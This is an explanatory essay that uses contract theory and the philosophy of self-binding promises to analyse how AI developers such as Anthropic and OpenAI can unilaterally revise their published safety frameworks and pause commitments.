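# Renegotiation-Proofness and the Unilateral Revision of AI Developers' Safety Pledges

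## What AI developers pledge and who may change the pledge

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, summarizes the policy's pause commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, without needing the agreement of anyone outside the company, Anthropic dropped that promise and kept a narrower one to delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

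That is the puzzle. A promise to hold back is useful to other people only if it survives until holding back gets expensive, and Anthropic could withdraw this one by a decision of its own board. The company had not hidden the fact. A member of its staff, in a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out on the day of the change that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP", while granting that readers easily took the policy for "binding ourselves to the mast". The image comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and the ropes held because the crew had orders to ignore him when he begged for release. The RSP had no such crew. (Pausing itself remains an option: on November 30, 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models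 to improve safety*, the company's chief executive wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.)

Economists who study contracts call a contract renegotiation-proof if its parties will never all prefer to replace it. They doubt promises that fail this test, because everyone can foresee the rewriting. A safety framework looks even weaker than such a promise, because the developer can make a unilateral revision, a change to a pledge without the consent of the people it addressed.

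### How an if-then commitment works

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it described the original RSP as a set of conditional, or if-then, commitments. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a delay. It then names the safeguards and promises not to go ahead until they are in place. The promise to wait matters most, because without it the developer has only forecast a capability and planned safeguards.

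OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for models that could help create biological or chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give novices, people with only basic training in a relevant field, meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. OpenAI must then put strong security controls around the model, and must have protections against misuse working before it lets outsiders use the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for such a model, so the framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

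To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI staff run automated tests before a release and compare the results with scores they chose beforehand as warning signs. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

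The evidence on whether a model has passed a threshold is often poor. Anthropic reported that its models had come to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic chose to be cautious and applied the safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. If-then pledges leave much to judgment, and the company that makes the judgment also bears the burden of the safeguards.

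Anthropic gave several reasons for making such promises, and most of them depend on somebody believing the promise. The RSP was supposed to make Anthropic's engineers treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, which works less well if they expect management to waive the requirement. Anthropic also hoped that other developers would follow, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Finally, it hoped that a model reaching a threshold would give governments a reason to act. Reaching a threshold is a stronger signal from a company that has bound itself to stop there than from one that has only said it would consider stopping.

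### Who may amend the frameworks

Section 4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, contains the rule for changing the policy. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has the same rule verbatim, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's fullest procedure is in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which it has since replaced. The 2025 text keeps the same basic chain, from the advisory group to the leadership.

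| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | Who else has a role | What others get to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.0 and 3.4 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults | The public gets the new text on or before the day it takes effect, with a log of changes |
| OpenAI, beta version, December 2023 | Any team, with evidence for and against | The leadership, though the board may reverse it | The Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the case | The board and staff see the documents; the procedure sets no public notice |
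| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group recommends | The leadership | A board committee, which oversees decisions | The published text carries a change log |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee who carries out the RSP and settles questions about what it means. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects part of Anthropic's board and is the closest to an outside party of anyone in the table. But the board need only consult the trust about changes to the policy, even though the same document requires the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the company wants to justify going ahead largely on the ground that rival models pose the danger anyway.

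The notice period can be zero days. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. Readers could compare the old and new texts and complain, which has some value, but there was no time for a complaint to delay the change.

OpenAI wrote in its beta text that its leadership could make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, which had no ability to "filibuster". The leadership also appointed the group's members. The board could overrule the leadership. That power is a check on the chief executive, but it does not protect people outside the company who relied on the earlier wording.

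In the 2025 version, OpenAI included an instruction to halt at the Critical threshold, but also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that threshold. The company therefore planned to revise its most demanding pledge before the pledge could constrain it. This may be sensible, since the missing safeguards still needed writing, but it makes the halt hard to rely on. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way as the company's Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold.

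Amendments are also frequent. The RSP's web page lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026 (Anthropic 2026). Many of the changes are small, and some tighten the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Both companies call their frameworks living documents, and they have a case for allowing amendments. When Anthropic wrote the first RSP, language models were essentially chat programs, and rules that nobody could amend would by now require the wrong tests for the wrong risks. But the companies can remove a promise through the same procedure they use to fix a bad test.

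### Refusal, enforcement and detection

A pledge may lack a counterparty, a court that will enforce the pledge, or an observer who can detect a breach. A counterparty is the other side of an agreement, whose consent is needed for any change. For example, a firm that has borrowed from a bank cannot lower its own interest rate unless the bank agrees. Nobody in the table can refuse a change to Anthropic's or OpenAI's pledges in this way.

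Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework". California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish similar frameworks, but Anthropic addresses those requirements in separate public documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. A legal duty to have a framework also differs from a duty to keep a particular promise in it.

The companies' most developed measures are for detection. Under version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic lets employees report suspected violations anonymously and commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether the results were safe. If Anthropic cuts important material from the public risk report on its most capable models, it must show a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer, who publishes an assessment. OpenAI promises outside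 testing of its models when it judges that they need a deeper look and when such testing is "available and feasible".

None of this replaces a counterparty. Suppose a court stood ready to enforce every line of the RSP and an inspector sat in on every meeting. Anthropic's board could still change the text in the morning and comply with the new text in the afternoon. (The reverse is true as well. A veto over amendments achieves little if the company can quietly ignore the policy, or ignore it openly and suffer nothing.)

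In a similar but minor case in 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days past the three-month limit. The new version of the policy extended the limit to six months. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic's reason for the change, that rushed testing is worse testing, is a decent one, but the company that missed the deadline was also the one that extended it. The focus here is the lack of a counterparty, so this section discusses courts and observers only where they affect what a counterparty could do.

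### Before and after the event

Four terms from economics help in thinking about changes to a pledge, and one example illustrates them all. On Monday a teacher announces an exam for Friday to make the pupils study. By Friday morning they have studied. Holding the exam would now only make them nervous and leave the teacher with a weekend of marking, so cancelling it would suit everyone.

*Ex ante* and *ex post* mean before and after the event or decision that a commitment exists to govern. Here that is the pupils' decision to study, so Monday is *ex ante* and Friday morning is *ex post*. Calling off the exam would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, if we leave aside any pupil who was counting on a top mark. The teacher also faces time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today will no longer look best to the same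 decision-maker when it is time to carry it out. The pupils can foresee all this on Monday, and if they do, they have no reason to study, so the announcement fails before anyone breaks a promise.

The same terms fit a pause commitment, although the frameworks do not apply them this way. Ex ante is the day the developer publishes its pledge, and ex post is the day a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Publishing requires little of the developer and may win over employees, customers and legislators. Pausing means giving up revenue and perhaps a technical lead, after the developer has already gained much of the goodwill. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in situations its remaining commitments do not cover. This describes how the company expects to choose ex post. It may well pause, but outsiders cannot rely on that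 in advance.

The February change may not have been due to time inconsistency, though. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company conceded that this had not happened yet, but said it was likely enough to prepare for. If that is right, the old plan was a mistake, and it was sensible for Anthropic to change it after recognizing this. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a correction from time inconsistency, because a developer that merely finds its promise burdensome can offer the same argument.

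The pupils and the teacher would both agree to cancel the exam, which is good evidence that cancelling leaves neither side worse off. When a developer weakens a safety pledge, the people who would bear the risk might lose or, on Anthropic's argument, might even gain. A unilateral revision provides no such evidence. If a counterparty could refuse the change, it would first have to be persuaded that those people would gain, and its consent would give everyone else some evidence of that.

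## Why a contract that both parties would rewrite is not believed

Contract theorists often use the example of a teacher who calls off Friday's exam. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, describe it briefly without numbers, but numbers make it easier to see where the promise fails. Suppose that studying lowers the pupils' payoff by 3 and raises the teacher's by 10. Holding the exam lowers both payoffs by 1, and pupils who sit it unprepared fail and lose a further 5. Each cell of the table lists the teacher's payoff first and the pupils' second.

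| | Exam goes ahead | Teacher cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils studied | (9, −4) | (10, −3) |
| Pupils did not study | (−1, −6) | (0, 0) |

If nobody can call the exam off, the pupils compare −4 with −6 and study, and the result is (9, −4). Suppose instead that the two sides can talk on Friday morning. If the pupils have studied, cancelling moves the result from (9, −4) to (10, −3). If they have not, it moves the result from (−1, −6) to (0, 0). Both sides gain from cancelling whether or not the pupils studied, so the exam never happens. The pupils can work this out on Monday, so they compare −3 for studying with 0 for not studying. They do not study, and the result is (0, 0).

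At (0, 0), the two sides together are 5 worse off than with a fixed exam, although the pupils do better. If nobody could cancel, the teacher could offer the pupils a class trip, worth 6 to them and costing the teacher 6, in return for accepting the exam. Both sides would then do better, at (3, 2). When cancelling is possible, the teacher has no reason to offer the trip.

### Renegotiation-proofness as a constraint

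Dewatripont and Maskin's general result concerns complete contracts, which specify what will happen in every circumstance the parties can observe. The chance to renegotiate such a contract never helps the parties ex ante. If rewriting it on Friday led to something better, as judged on Monday, they could have written that outcome into Monday's contract. The chance to renegotiate hurts them whenever the best plan on Monday is no longer the best plan on Friday.

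This result assumes that the contract is complete. If a contract does not cover some event, the parties may well gain by revising it later to fill the gap with what they have learned. AI developers wrote their safety frameworks before they knew which safeguards they would need, so this result alone does not show that revising a framework is a mistake.

The promised exam is not renegotiation-proof, because by Friday both sides would rather drop it. It would be if the school needed marks for its reports, so that holding the exam brought the teacher a net gain of 2 instead of a loss of 1. The teacher would then refuse to cancel, and the pupils would study (assuming they cannot compensate the teacher for cancelling). The promise would be believable because somebody who can refuse the change would still want to refuse it on Friday.

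Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, explain why the parties cannot do better by signing a contract that they expect to rewrite. Suppose an employer offers contract A and later replaces it with contract B. The employee foresees the replacement and behaves from the start as if B were in force, so the employer could simply have offered B. B will last, because if some contract C could displace it, the employer would have gone straight from A to C. The argument depends on the employer making both offers. Where that holds, anyone looking for the best contract can ignore any that the parties would rewrite.

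Renegotiation-proofness is therefore an additional constraint on contract design, as *Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims* (Boukouras, 2014) describes it. A designer must find terms that both parties will sign, that give each of them a reason to act as planned, and that they will not both want to replace. Adding a constraint can shrink the set of available contracts but never enlarge it, which is another way to see why renegotiation cannot help.

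### When carrying out the contract reveals too much

In the exam story, the parties' aims change because the studying is over and nobody can undo it. Aims can also change because somebody learns something. Dewatripont and Maskin work through a case in which the parties learn something by carrying out the contract, and their aims change as a result.

At date 0, a firm that dislikes risk buys insurance against bad times from an insurer that is indifferent to risk. The firm then learns its profitability, θ, which is low (θ₁) with probability p₁ or high (θ₂) with probability p₂. The insurer cannot observe θ, only how many people the firm employs at date 1 and at date 2.

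The firm wants a payment in bad times, but it could also collect the payment in good times by pretending that times are bad. The insurer can use employment to tell the difference, because workers produce more in good times and a shortage of them therefore costs the firm more. Under full commitment, the best contract pays the bad-times benefit only if the firm employs fewer people than it profitably could. In good times the firm hires until the last worker's output just covers the wage, which is efficient. In bad times it stops short of that point in both periods. Hiring too few workers is wasteful once times are bad, but without it the insurer could not offer as much cover.

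In a small example (the numbers are not Dewatripont and Maskin's), a firm can hire one worker in each of two periods at a wage of 10. The worker produces 12 per period in bad times and 20 in good times, so leaving the post empty in both periods costs the firm 4 in bad times and 20 in good times. The insurer can then pay a firm that leaves the post empty up to 20 more than one that fills it, without giving a firm in good times a reason to pretend that times are bad.

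At date 1, a firm in bad times leaves the post empty and a firm in good times fills it, so the insurer learns which kind of firm it has insured. If times are bad, leaving the post empty at date 2 no longer serves any purpose. The worker would produce 12 for a wage of 10, so the firm and the insurer can agree to fill the post and share the 2. This is a Pareto improvement ex post, but a firm in good times can anticipate it. It can pretend that times are bad by leaving the post empty at date 1, wait for the insurer to let it fill the post at date 2, and lose 10 instead of 20. The insurer therefore has to reduce the cover.

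Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the insurer makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal at date 2. If the contract assigns the firm a single employment plan for each state, it can survive that proposal in only two ways. One is to hide the firm's type at date 1:

l₁₁ = l₂₁

Here l₁₁ is employment at date 1 in bad times and l₂₁ is employment at date 1 in good times. If the two are equal, the insurer learns nothing by watching. The alternative is to make employment at date 2 efficient from the outset:

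θ₁f₂(l₁₁, l₁₂) = w₂

The left side is what the last worker hired at date 2 adds to output in bad times, and w₂ is that worker's wage. If the two are equal, changing the number of jobs brings no further gain. In the example, either method leaves only one period in which an empty post can distinguish bad times from good, so the largest safe difference in payments falls from 20 to 10.

Hiding the type works because it makes any waiver expensive. Suppose the insurer offers at date 2 to let the firm fill the post in exchange for a benefit smaller by 2. If times are bad, the firm accepts and the insurer saves 2. If times are good, the firm also accepts and collects 8 that the contract was not meant to give it.

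There is also a compromise, in which a firm in good times sometimes imitates a firm in bad times at date 1. Let β be the probability that it does. The insurer will leave the contract alone if

p₂β(θ₂ − θ₁)f₂ ≥ p₁(θ₁f₂ − w₂)

The left side is the extra money the insurer should expect to concede to a firm that has been pretending in good times, and the right side is the insurer's expected gain from adding a worker in bad times. With the numbers above, the condition becomes 8p₂β ≥ 2p₁. If good and bad times are equally likely, a firm in good times has to pretend at least a quarter of the time. The parties deliberately keep the insurer partly uninformed, because an insurer that knew the truth would agree to renegotiate. Dewatripont (1989) found a similar difficulty in labour contracts, where information revealed during the contract makes renegotiation possible.

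### Work already done and money already spent

Pay for performance has the same weakness as the exam. An employer who cannot see how hard an employee works can offer more money for a good result. This exposes the employee to bad luck, but it also gives them a reason to work hard. However, the result often comes some time after the work, and the two can renegotiate in between.

Suppose that hard work succeeds three times in four and slack work one time in four. Hard work reduces the employee's satisfaction by 1 unit, and a wage increases it by the square root of the amount. A wage of 9 for success and 1 for failure is then just enough to make hard work worthwhile, and costs the employer 7 on average. Once the work is over, the variable wage can no longer motivate the employee but still exposes them to risk. A guaranteed 6.25 would suit a hard-working employee equally well and save the employer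 0.75 on average, so they agree to switch. But an employee who expects a guaranteed 6.25 has no reason to work hard.

In the published version of their paper, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) conclude that the employer can get the employee to work hard only with some probability, not with certainty. Like an insurer, the employer then doesn't know who would accept a new offer, since a steadier wage meant for a hard worker would also attract a slacker. In the example, each small step toward a steadier wage saves the employer half as much on a hard worker as it adds to the pay of a slacker. If the contract makes the job only just worth taking, the employer therefore has no reason to replace the variable wage as long as the probability of hard work is no higher than two-thirds. The optimal contract lets the employee choose between safe pay, meant for one who has slacked, and riskier pay that is higher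 on average, meant for one who has worked hard.

Fudenberg and Tirole thought that executive pay in the 1980s looked roughly like this. Many managers could choose to convert a bonus into stock options, and so decide how much risk to take. They called this a casual impression, and firms could have had other reasons for such schemes. The theoretical result also depends on who makes the new offer. According to Wickelgren's *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (2003), later models in which the employee proposes the change give the opposite result, and the original incentives survive.

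Banks run into the problem when they have already lent money to a poor project. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) models a bank that lends 1 to an entrepreneur without knowing whether the project is good or poor. A good project pays off after one period. A poor one yields nothing until the bank lends another 1, after which it returns, say, 1.5. No bank would knowingly lend 2 to get back 1.5. But once the bank has lent the first 1, lending another 1 reduces its total loss from 1 to 0.5, so it lends. Entrepreneurs with poor projects gain personally if they finish and lose if the bank stops them halfway. They would not apply if they believed the bank would refuse the second loan, but they foresee that it will lend, so they apply.

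The economist János Kornai had called this pattern the "soft budget constraint" in socialist economies, where state enterprises ran at a loss because they expected the state to rescue them. Common explanations were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment, but Dewatripont and Maskin showed that a lender interested only in profit would behave the same way. A lender who cares about everybody's welfare also counts the entrepreneur's benefit from finishing, so it refinances more readily and its threat to stop is even less believable.

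### Contracts meant to influence outsiders

The insurer, the employer and the bank want to influence the other party to their contract, but an AI developer that publishes a safety pledge wants to influence people who have signed nothing, such as rival developers, legislators and customers. The closest match in contract theory is an agreement that two parties make to influence a third.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract sets severance pay so high that the firm would keep its workforce and output high even if the competitor entered. Expecting a crowded market and low prices, the competitor might decide not to enter. But suppose it enters anyway and cannot easily leave. The firm and its workers would then both gain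 by dropping the severance terms and cutting output to a more profitable level, and they will do so if they have the same information. The competitor foresees this, so the contract does not deter it.

The comparison between Dewatripont's contract and an AI safety pledge is imperfect. The competitor would like the contract to collapse, which would probably also be good for its future customers, while many readers of a safety pledge would like the pledge to hold. But the competitor and the readers both have to act on a promise that other people can change without their consent. The firm at least has to persuade its workers to change the contract, whereas a developer revising its own framework doesn't need another party's agreement.

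Dewatripont also found that the contract can work if the firm or the workers know something that the other side does not. Gerratana and Koçkesen show why with a small game in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, −1 if it enters and the established firm fights, and 2 if it enters and the established firm makes room. The established firm has either low or high costs, and only it knows which. It prefers to make room in either case, so without a contract the competitor enters. Gerratana and Koçkesen leave the established firm's payoffs as letters, so the numbers used here for that firm are illustrative. Making room is worth 2 more than fighting to a low-cost firm and 6 more to a high-cost one.

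Before the competitor decides whether to enter, the established firm promises to pay a bank 7 if it makes room for the competitor. If nobody could change this contract, the firm would fight whatever its costs, and the competitor would stay out. Renegotiation defeats this plan because, after entry, the firm offers the bank a flat payment of 1 to cancel the penalty. The bank gains by accepting, whether the firm's costs are low or high, since under the old contract the firm would fight and the bank would get nothing.

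If the penalty is lowered to 4, a high-cost firm pays it and makes room for the competitor, because doing so gains it 6. A low-cost firm would gain only 2, so it fights. It would rather pay the bank 1 to cancel the penalty, but the bank cannot verify its costs. A high-cost firm would make the same offer to avoid paying 4, and a bank that suspects this will refuse. A low-cost firm's threat to fight therefore remains credible. If p is the probability that costs are low, the competitor's expected payoff from entering is −p + 2(1 − p), which is negative when p is above two-thirds. The contract therefore keeps the competitor out if p is above two-thirds, but not if it is below.

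The smaller penalty is more credible because it lets the firm avoid fighting when fighting would hurt it most. Gerratana and Koçkesen write, "Credibility requires tolerance for the worst case scenarios". They compare this with a target for inflation or the budget deficit, which a government would most want to abandon when unemployment is high. They do not discuss AI, but the comparison suggests that a safety pledge might be more believable with an escape clause, a term written in advance that suspends the pledge in stated circumstances. In their model, however, the bank's suspicion protects the rest of the promise, so an escape clause alone would not stop a developer from rewriting the other terms.

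The outcome also depends on whether outsiders can read the contract. Gerratana and Kockesen (2013), in *Commitment without Reputation*, prove that if the competitor can see the contract, the established firm gets the best result that any renegotiation-proof strategy allows. If the contract is secret, more outcomes are possible. In the entry game with p above two-thirds, the competitor might stay out because it expects a threatening contract, or enter because it expects none, and either belief can turn out to be correct. Publishing the contract rules out entry in this case. AI developers publish their frameworks, but they can gain this advantage only for promises that would survive renegotiation.

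A new deal can be blocked by private information about the opponent's actions as well as about costs. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) studies contracts with a third party who cannot see what the opponent has done. In one example, a proposer makes a low or a high offer, and a responder accepts or rejects it. Without a contract, the responder would accept either, so the proposer makes a low offer. Suppose instead that the responder has agreed to pay a third party a fee, with a discount for rejecting the offer that makes up for the loss of a low one. After a low offer, the responder and the third party could both gain by changing the fee so that the responder accepts. But the third party refuses, because it cannot see the offer and a responder with a high one could claim it was low to get a lower fee. The responder's threat to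 reject a low offer therefore stands, and the proposer makes a high one.

A renegotiable contract of this kind does not always make a difference. In another of their examples, two players want to coordinate but disagree about how, and the contract changes nothing. The published paper, *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2012), finds that such contracts with a third party can still affect the outcome in a large class of games, but that they have no strategic effect if the parties can renegotiate without friction.

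The same is true of debt. Heavy borrowing can make a firm produce aggressively, because its shareholders keep the profits if the market does well and leave much of the loss to creditors if it does badly. A rival that sees the debt has a reason to produce less. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (Fulghieri and Nagarajan, 1992) models firms that can buy back their debt privately just before choosing how much to produce. If the firms and their creditors know the same things, the firms buy back all of it. Their rivals foresee this, so the debt gives them no reason to produce less.

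Fulghieri and Nagarajan then let one firm learn privately whether its prospects are good or poor. The firm still buys back all its debt if its prospects are good, but if they are poor it leaves some in place to persuade creditors that the debt is worth little, so that they sell the rest cheaply. The rival cannot tell at the time whether the firm has bought back all its debt, so it produces less as a precaution. The commitment therefore keeps some of its effect, and the firm benefits even when its prospects are good and it has no debt left.

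### Ways to prevent renegotiation

Courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that forbids changes to a contract, so adding one does not prevent renegotiation. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) cites a 1919 New York case in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." The parties can delete a clause against changes like any other. Contract theorists have therefore looked for arrangements that make renegotiation impossible, unprofitable or hard to agree on.

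Rigidity makes renegotiation impossible. In the insurance example, if a firm that leaves the post empty at date 1 cannot fill it at date 2, the insurer still discovers that times are bad, but there is nothing left to renegotiate, so the full cover of 20 is available again. Dewatripont and Maskin show that this works perfectly if the two periods are alike. If wages or output differ between the periods, or if the firm learns something important later on, the parties may regret being unable to adjust, because rigidity prevents justified changes as effectively as opportunistic ones.

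The parties can also limit what they observe. If the insurer never sees employment at date 1, it does not learn the firm's type and cannot make an offer tailored to that type at date 2. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that some firms may for this reason choose not to set up a monitoring or accounting system that they could easily afford. Hiding employment at date 2 would achieve nothing, because the firm would then hire the most profitable number of workers. Even hiding it at date 1 has a drawback, since the insurer can no longer make the benefit depend on employment in that period. Dewatripont and Maskin prove that hiding it is worthwhile only under particular conditions, for example if the firm is extremely averse to risk and good times are much better than bad.

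Dispersed lenders can make a rescue unprofitable. Suppose the first bank has only 1 to lend, so an entrepreneur with a poor project must get the second loan elsewhere. The first bank can raise the project's value by supervising it closely, but the second bank cannot see how closely. The second bank also demands a share of the return, so the first has less reason to make the effort. With weaker supervision the project might return 0.9 instead of 1.5, and nobody will lend 1 to get back 0.9. Entrepreneurs with poor projects therefore expect the money to run out and do not apply. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention the simpler reason that a larger number of creditors find it harder to agree.

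Dispersed lenders may also turn away excellent projects that need two periods of funding. When Dewatripont and Maskin add such projects to their model, they find that the economy can settle into either of two patterns, one with small banks and quick projects and one with large banks and slower, more profitable projects. Everyone may be better off in the second, even though its banks also finance the poor projects. A commitment never to extend a loan is therefore valuable only if most of the projects it stops should be stopped.

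A penalty owed to an outsider prevents renegotiation only if the outsider will not waive it. The teacher and the pupils could sign an agreement to pay the school caretaker 20 if they ever cancel the exam. On Friday morning, cancelling is worth 1 to each side, so neither would pay its share of the 20. But the caretaker gets nothing if the exam goes ahead, and so would accept 0.5 to waive the penalty, and the exam would be cancelled. A larger penalty would not help, because the caretaker would waive 2,000 as readily as 20. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that the outsider must be incorruptible. They expect that where commitment is valuable enough, people might earn a living from a reputation for refusing such offers.

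Boukouras proposes a way to block renegotiation without relying on incorruptible people. The parties issue claims, each of which entitles its holder to a large payment if they renegotiate. If they know how many claims exist, they can offer a tiny price for each one, and every holder sells, because a single missing claim would stop the renegotiation and leave all the claims worthless. To prevent this, the parties could keep themselves from knowing the number by printing a large pile of claims, destroying a random handful without counting, and giving the rest away in a marketplace. They could never be sure they had bought back every claim, and the risk of having to pay even one holder would deter them from renegotiating. Boukouras also argues that public court hearings would make secret deals unenforceable, since a party that sued over a broken deal would alert the claim holders. The scheme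 proves that renegotiation can in principle be blocked, and Boukouras presents it as mainly a theoretical contribution.

Attar and colleagues do without outsiders. They return to Fudenberg and Tirole's employer and employee and add a private channel to the original contract. If the employer proposes new terms after the work is over, the employee can secretly report this through the channel, which triggers a coin toss that only the employee sees. The toss either improves or worsens the employee's terms under the original contract. If the terms improve, the employee rejects the proposal and collects the improved terms at the employer's expense, and if they worsen, the employee accepts the proposal. When the stakes of the toss are high enough, the employer loses on average by proposing anything, and so proposes nothing. The original pay scheme stays in place and the employee works hard with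 certainty, which Fudenberg and Tirole had found impossible with simpler contracts.

The report and the toss must stay secret while the two sides negotiate, or the employer could tailor the proposal to them. They must become verifiable when the employer pays under the original contract, so that a court can check the amount. Attar and colleagues show that existing cryptographic tools can do this. But the scheme also requires that the employee keep every right under the old contract until both sides have agreed to a new one. If the employer could withdraw the contract without the employee's consent, the employee could not hold the employer to it after a good toss. Attar and colleagues note that their method does not in general extend to such cases.

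## Why a pledge that one party can rewrite is weaker still

An AI developer can change its published safety framework without anyone's agreement, whereas the teacher, the insurer and the employer each need someone else's to change their terms. Philosophers have long doubted that a promise of this kind can bind. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Civil Laws*. He wrote that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of the state, because he can repeal any law he dislikes, and anyone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free. Hobbes applied this to everyone, writing that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound."

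### Bound only to oneself

The philosopher Marcus Singer gave the argument its modern form in 1959. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains, it rests on three claims. Anyone who is owed a duty holds a right against the person who owes it. The holder of a right can give it up, which frees the other person from the duty. And nobody can release themselves from a duty. If people owed duties to themselves, they could release themselves from those duties, which the third claim rules out, so there can be no duties to oneself. On this view, someone who says "I promise myself to exercise more" is only announcing a firm intention.

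A safety pledge is not literally a promise to oneself, since the developer addresses it to the public. But if a friend owes you five dollars, you are the one who can waive the debt, and Anthropic's board kept the corresponding power when it wrote the amendment rule into the RSP. On the point that Singer's argument turns on, the pledge therefore looks like a promise to oneself. (Singer was writing about individuals, so applying the argument to a company is a further step. The company may also owe the public things it cannot waive, such as honesty about its intentions.)

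The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a lawmaker who passes a law for everybody is bound by it until it is repealed, even if he has the power to repeal it. Paul Schofield, a critic of this view, compares such a person to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, answers that the keys are harder to use than they look. Suppose a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, and a leading scientist does the same after carefully weighing the risk and possible benefit. Yuliya Kanygina, from whom Schaab takes the example, argues that only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself. Release takes reflection, and an attempt at it can fail. The detainee also remains handcuffed until she uses the keys.

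This reply fits part of the AI case well. While the RSP contained its original pause commitment, Anthropic would have violated its own policy by going ahead without the required safeguards, and its employees could have said so. But the reply does not cover changes to the policy's text. Schaab quotes Daniel Muñoz's remark that a sovereign who has forbidden littering has a reason not to litter without first changing the law, which is much less than a reason not to litter. Schaab thinks the hurdles to self-release can close this gap for individuals. But those hurdles screen out rash or confused decisions, so a board that deliberates for months before dropping a promise to pause has cleared them all.

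### Plans that look worse when the time comes

Economists encountered the same difficulty when they asked whether people would believe a promise, whatever its moral force. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can fail to get the best result for its citizens by choosing, at every date, what is best for them from then on.

One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. A government may announce that it will never build any, but people who realize it will want to protect existing houses build there anyway, and the government then builds the dams and levees. Patents work similarly. After somebody has invented a new product, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but a government known to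 cancel patents at that stage would get fewer inventions.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at each date, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that the government will choose in the same way later. Take two periods. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures social welfare. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on what they expect π₂ to be. When the second period arrives, x₁ lies in the past, and the government picks the π₂ for which

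∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

Here X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which the public's decisions respond to policy. The equation counts the direct effect of π₂ and its effect on what people do in the second period. A government that could fix π₂ at the outset would add another term to the left side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

This term is the value of changing people's earlier decisions by changing what they expect. In the flood plain example, it is the value of people not building houses there. The consistent policy is best only if this term is zero, which means that expectations of π₂ do not affect x₁ or that the effect does not matter.

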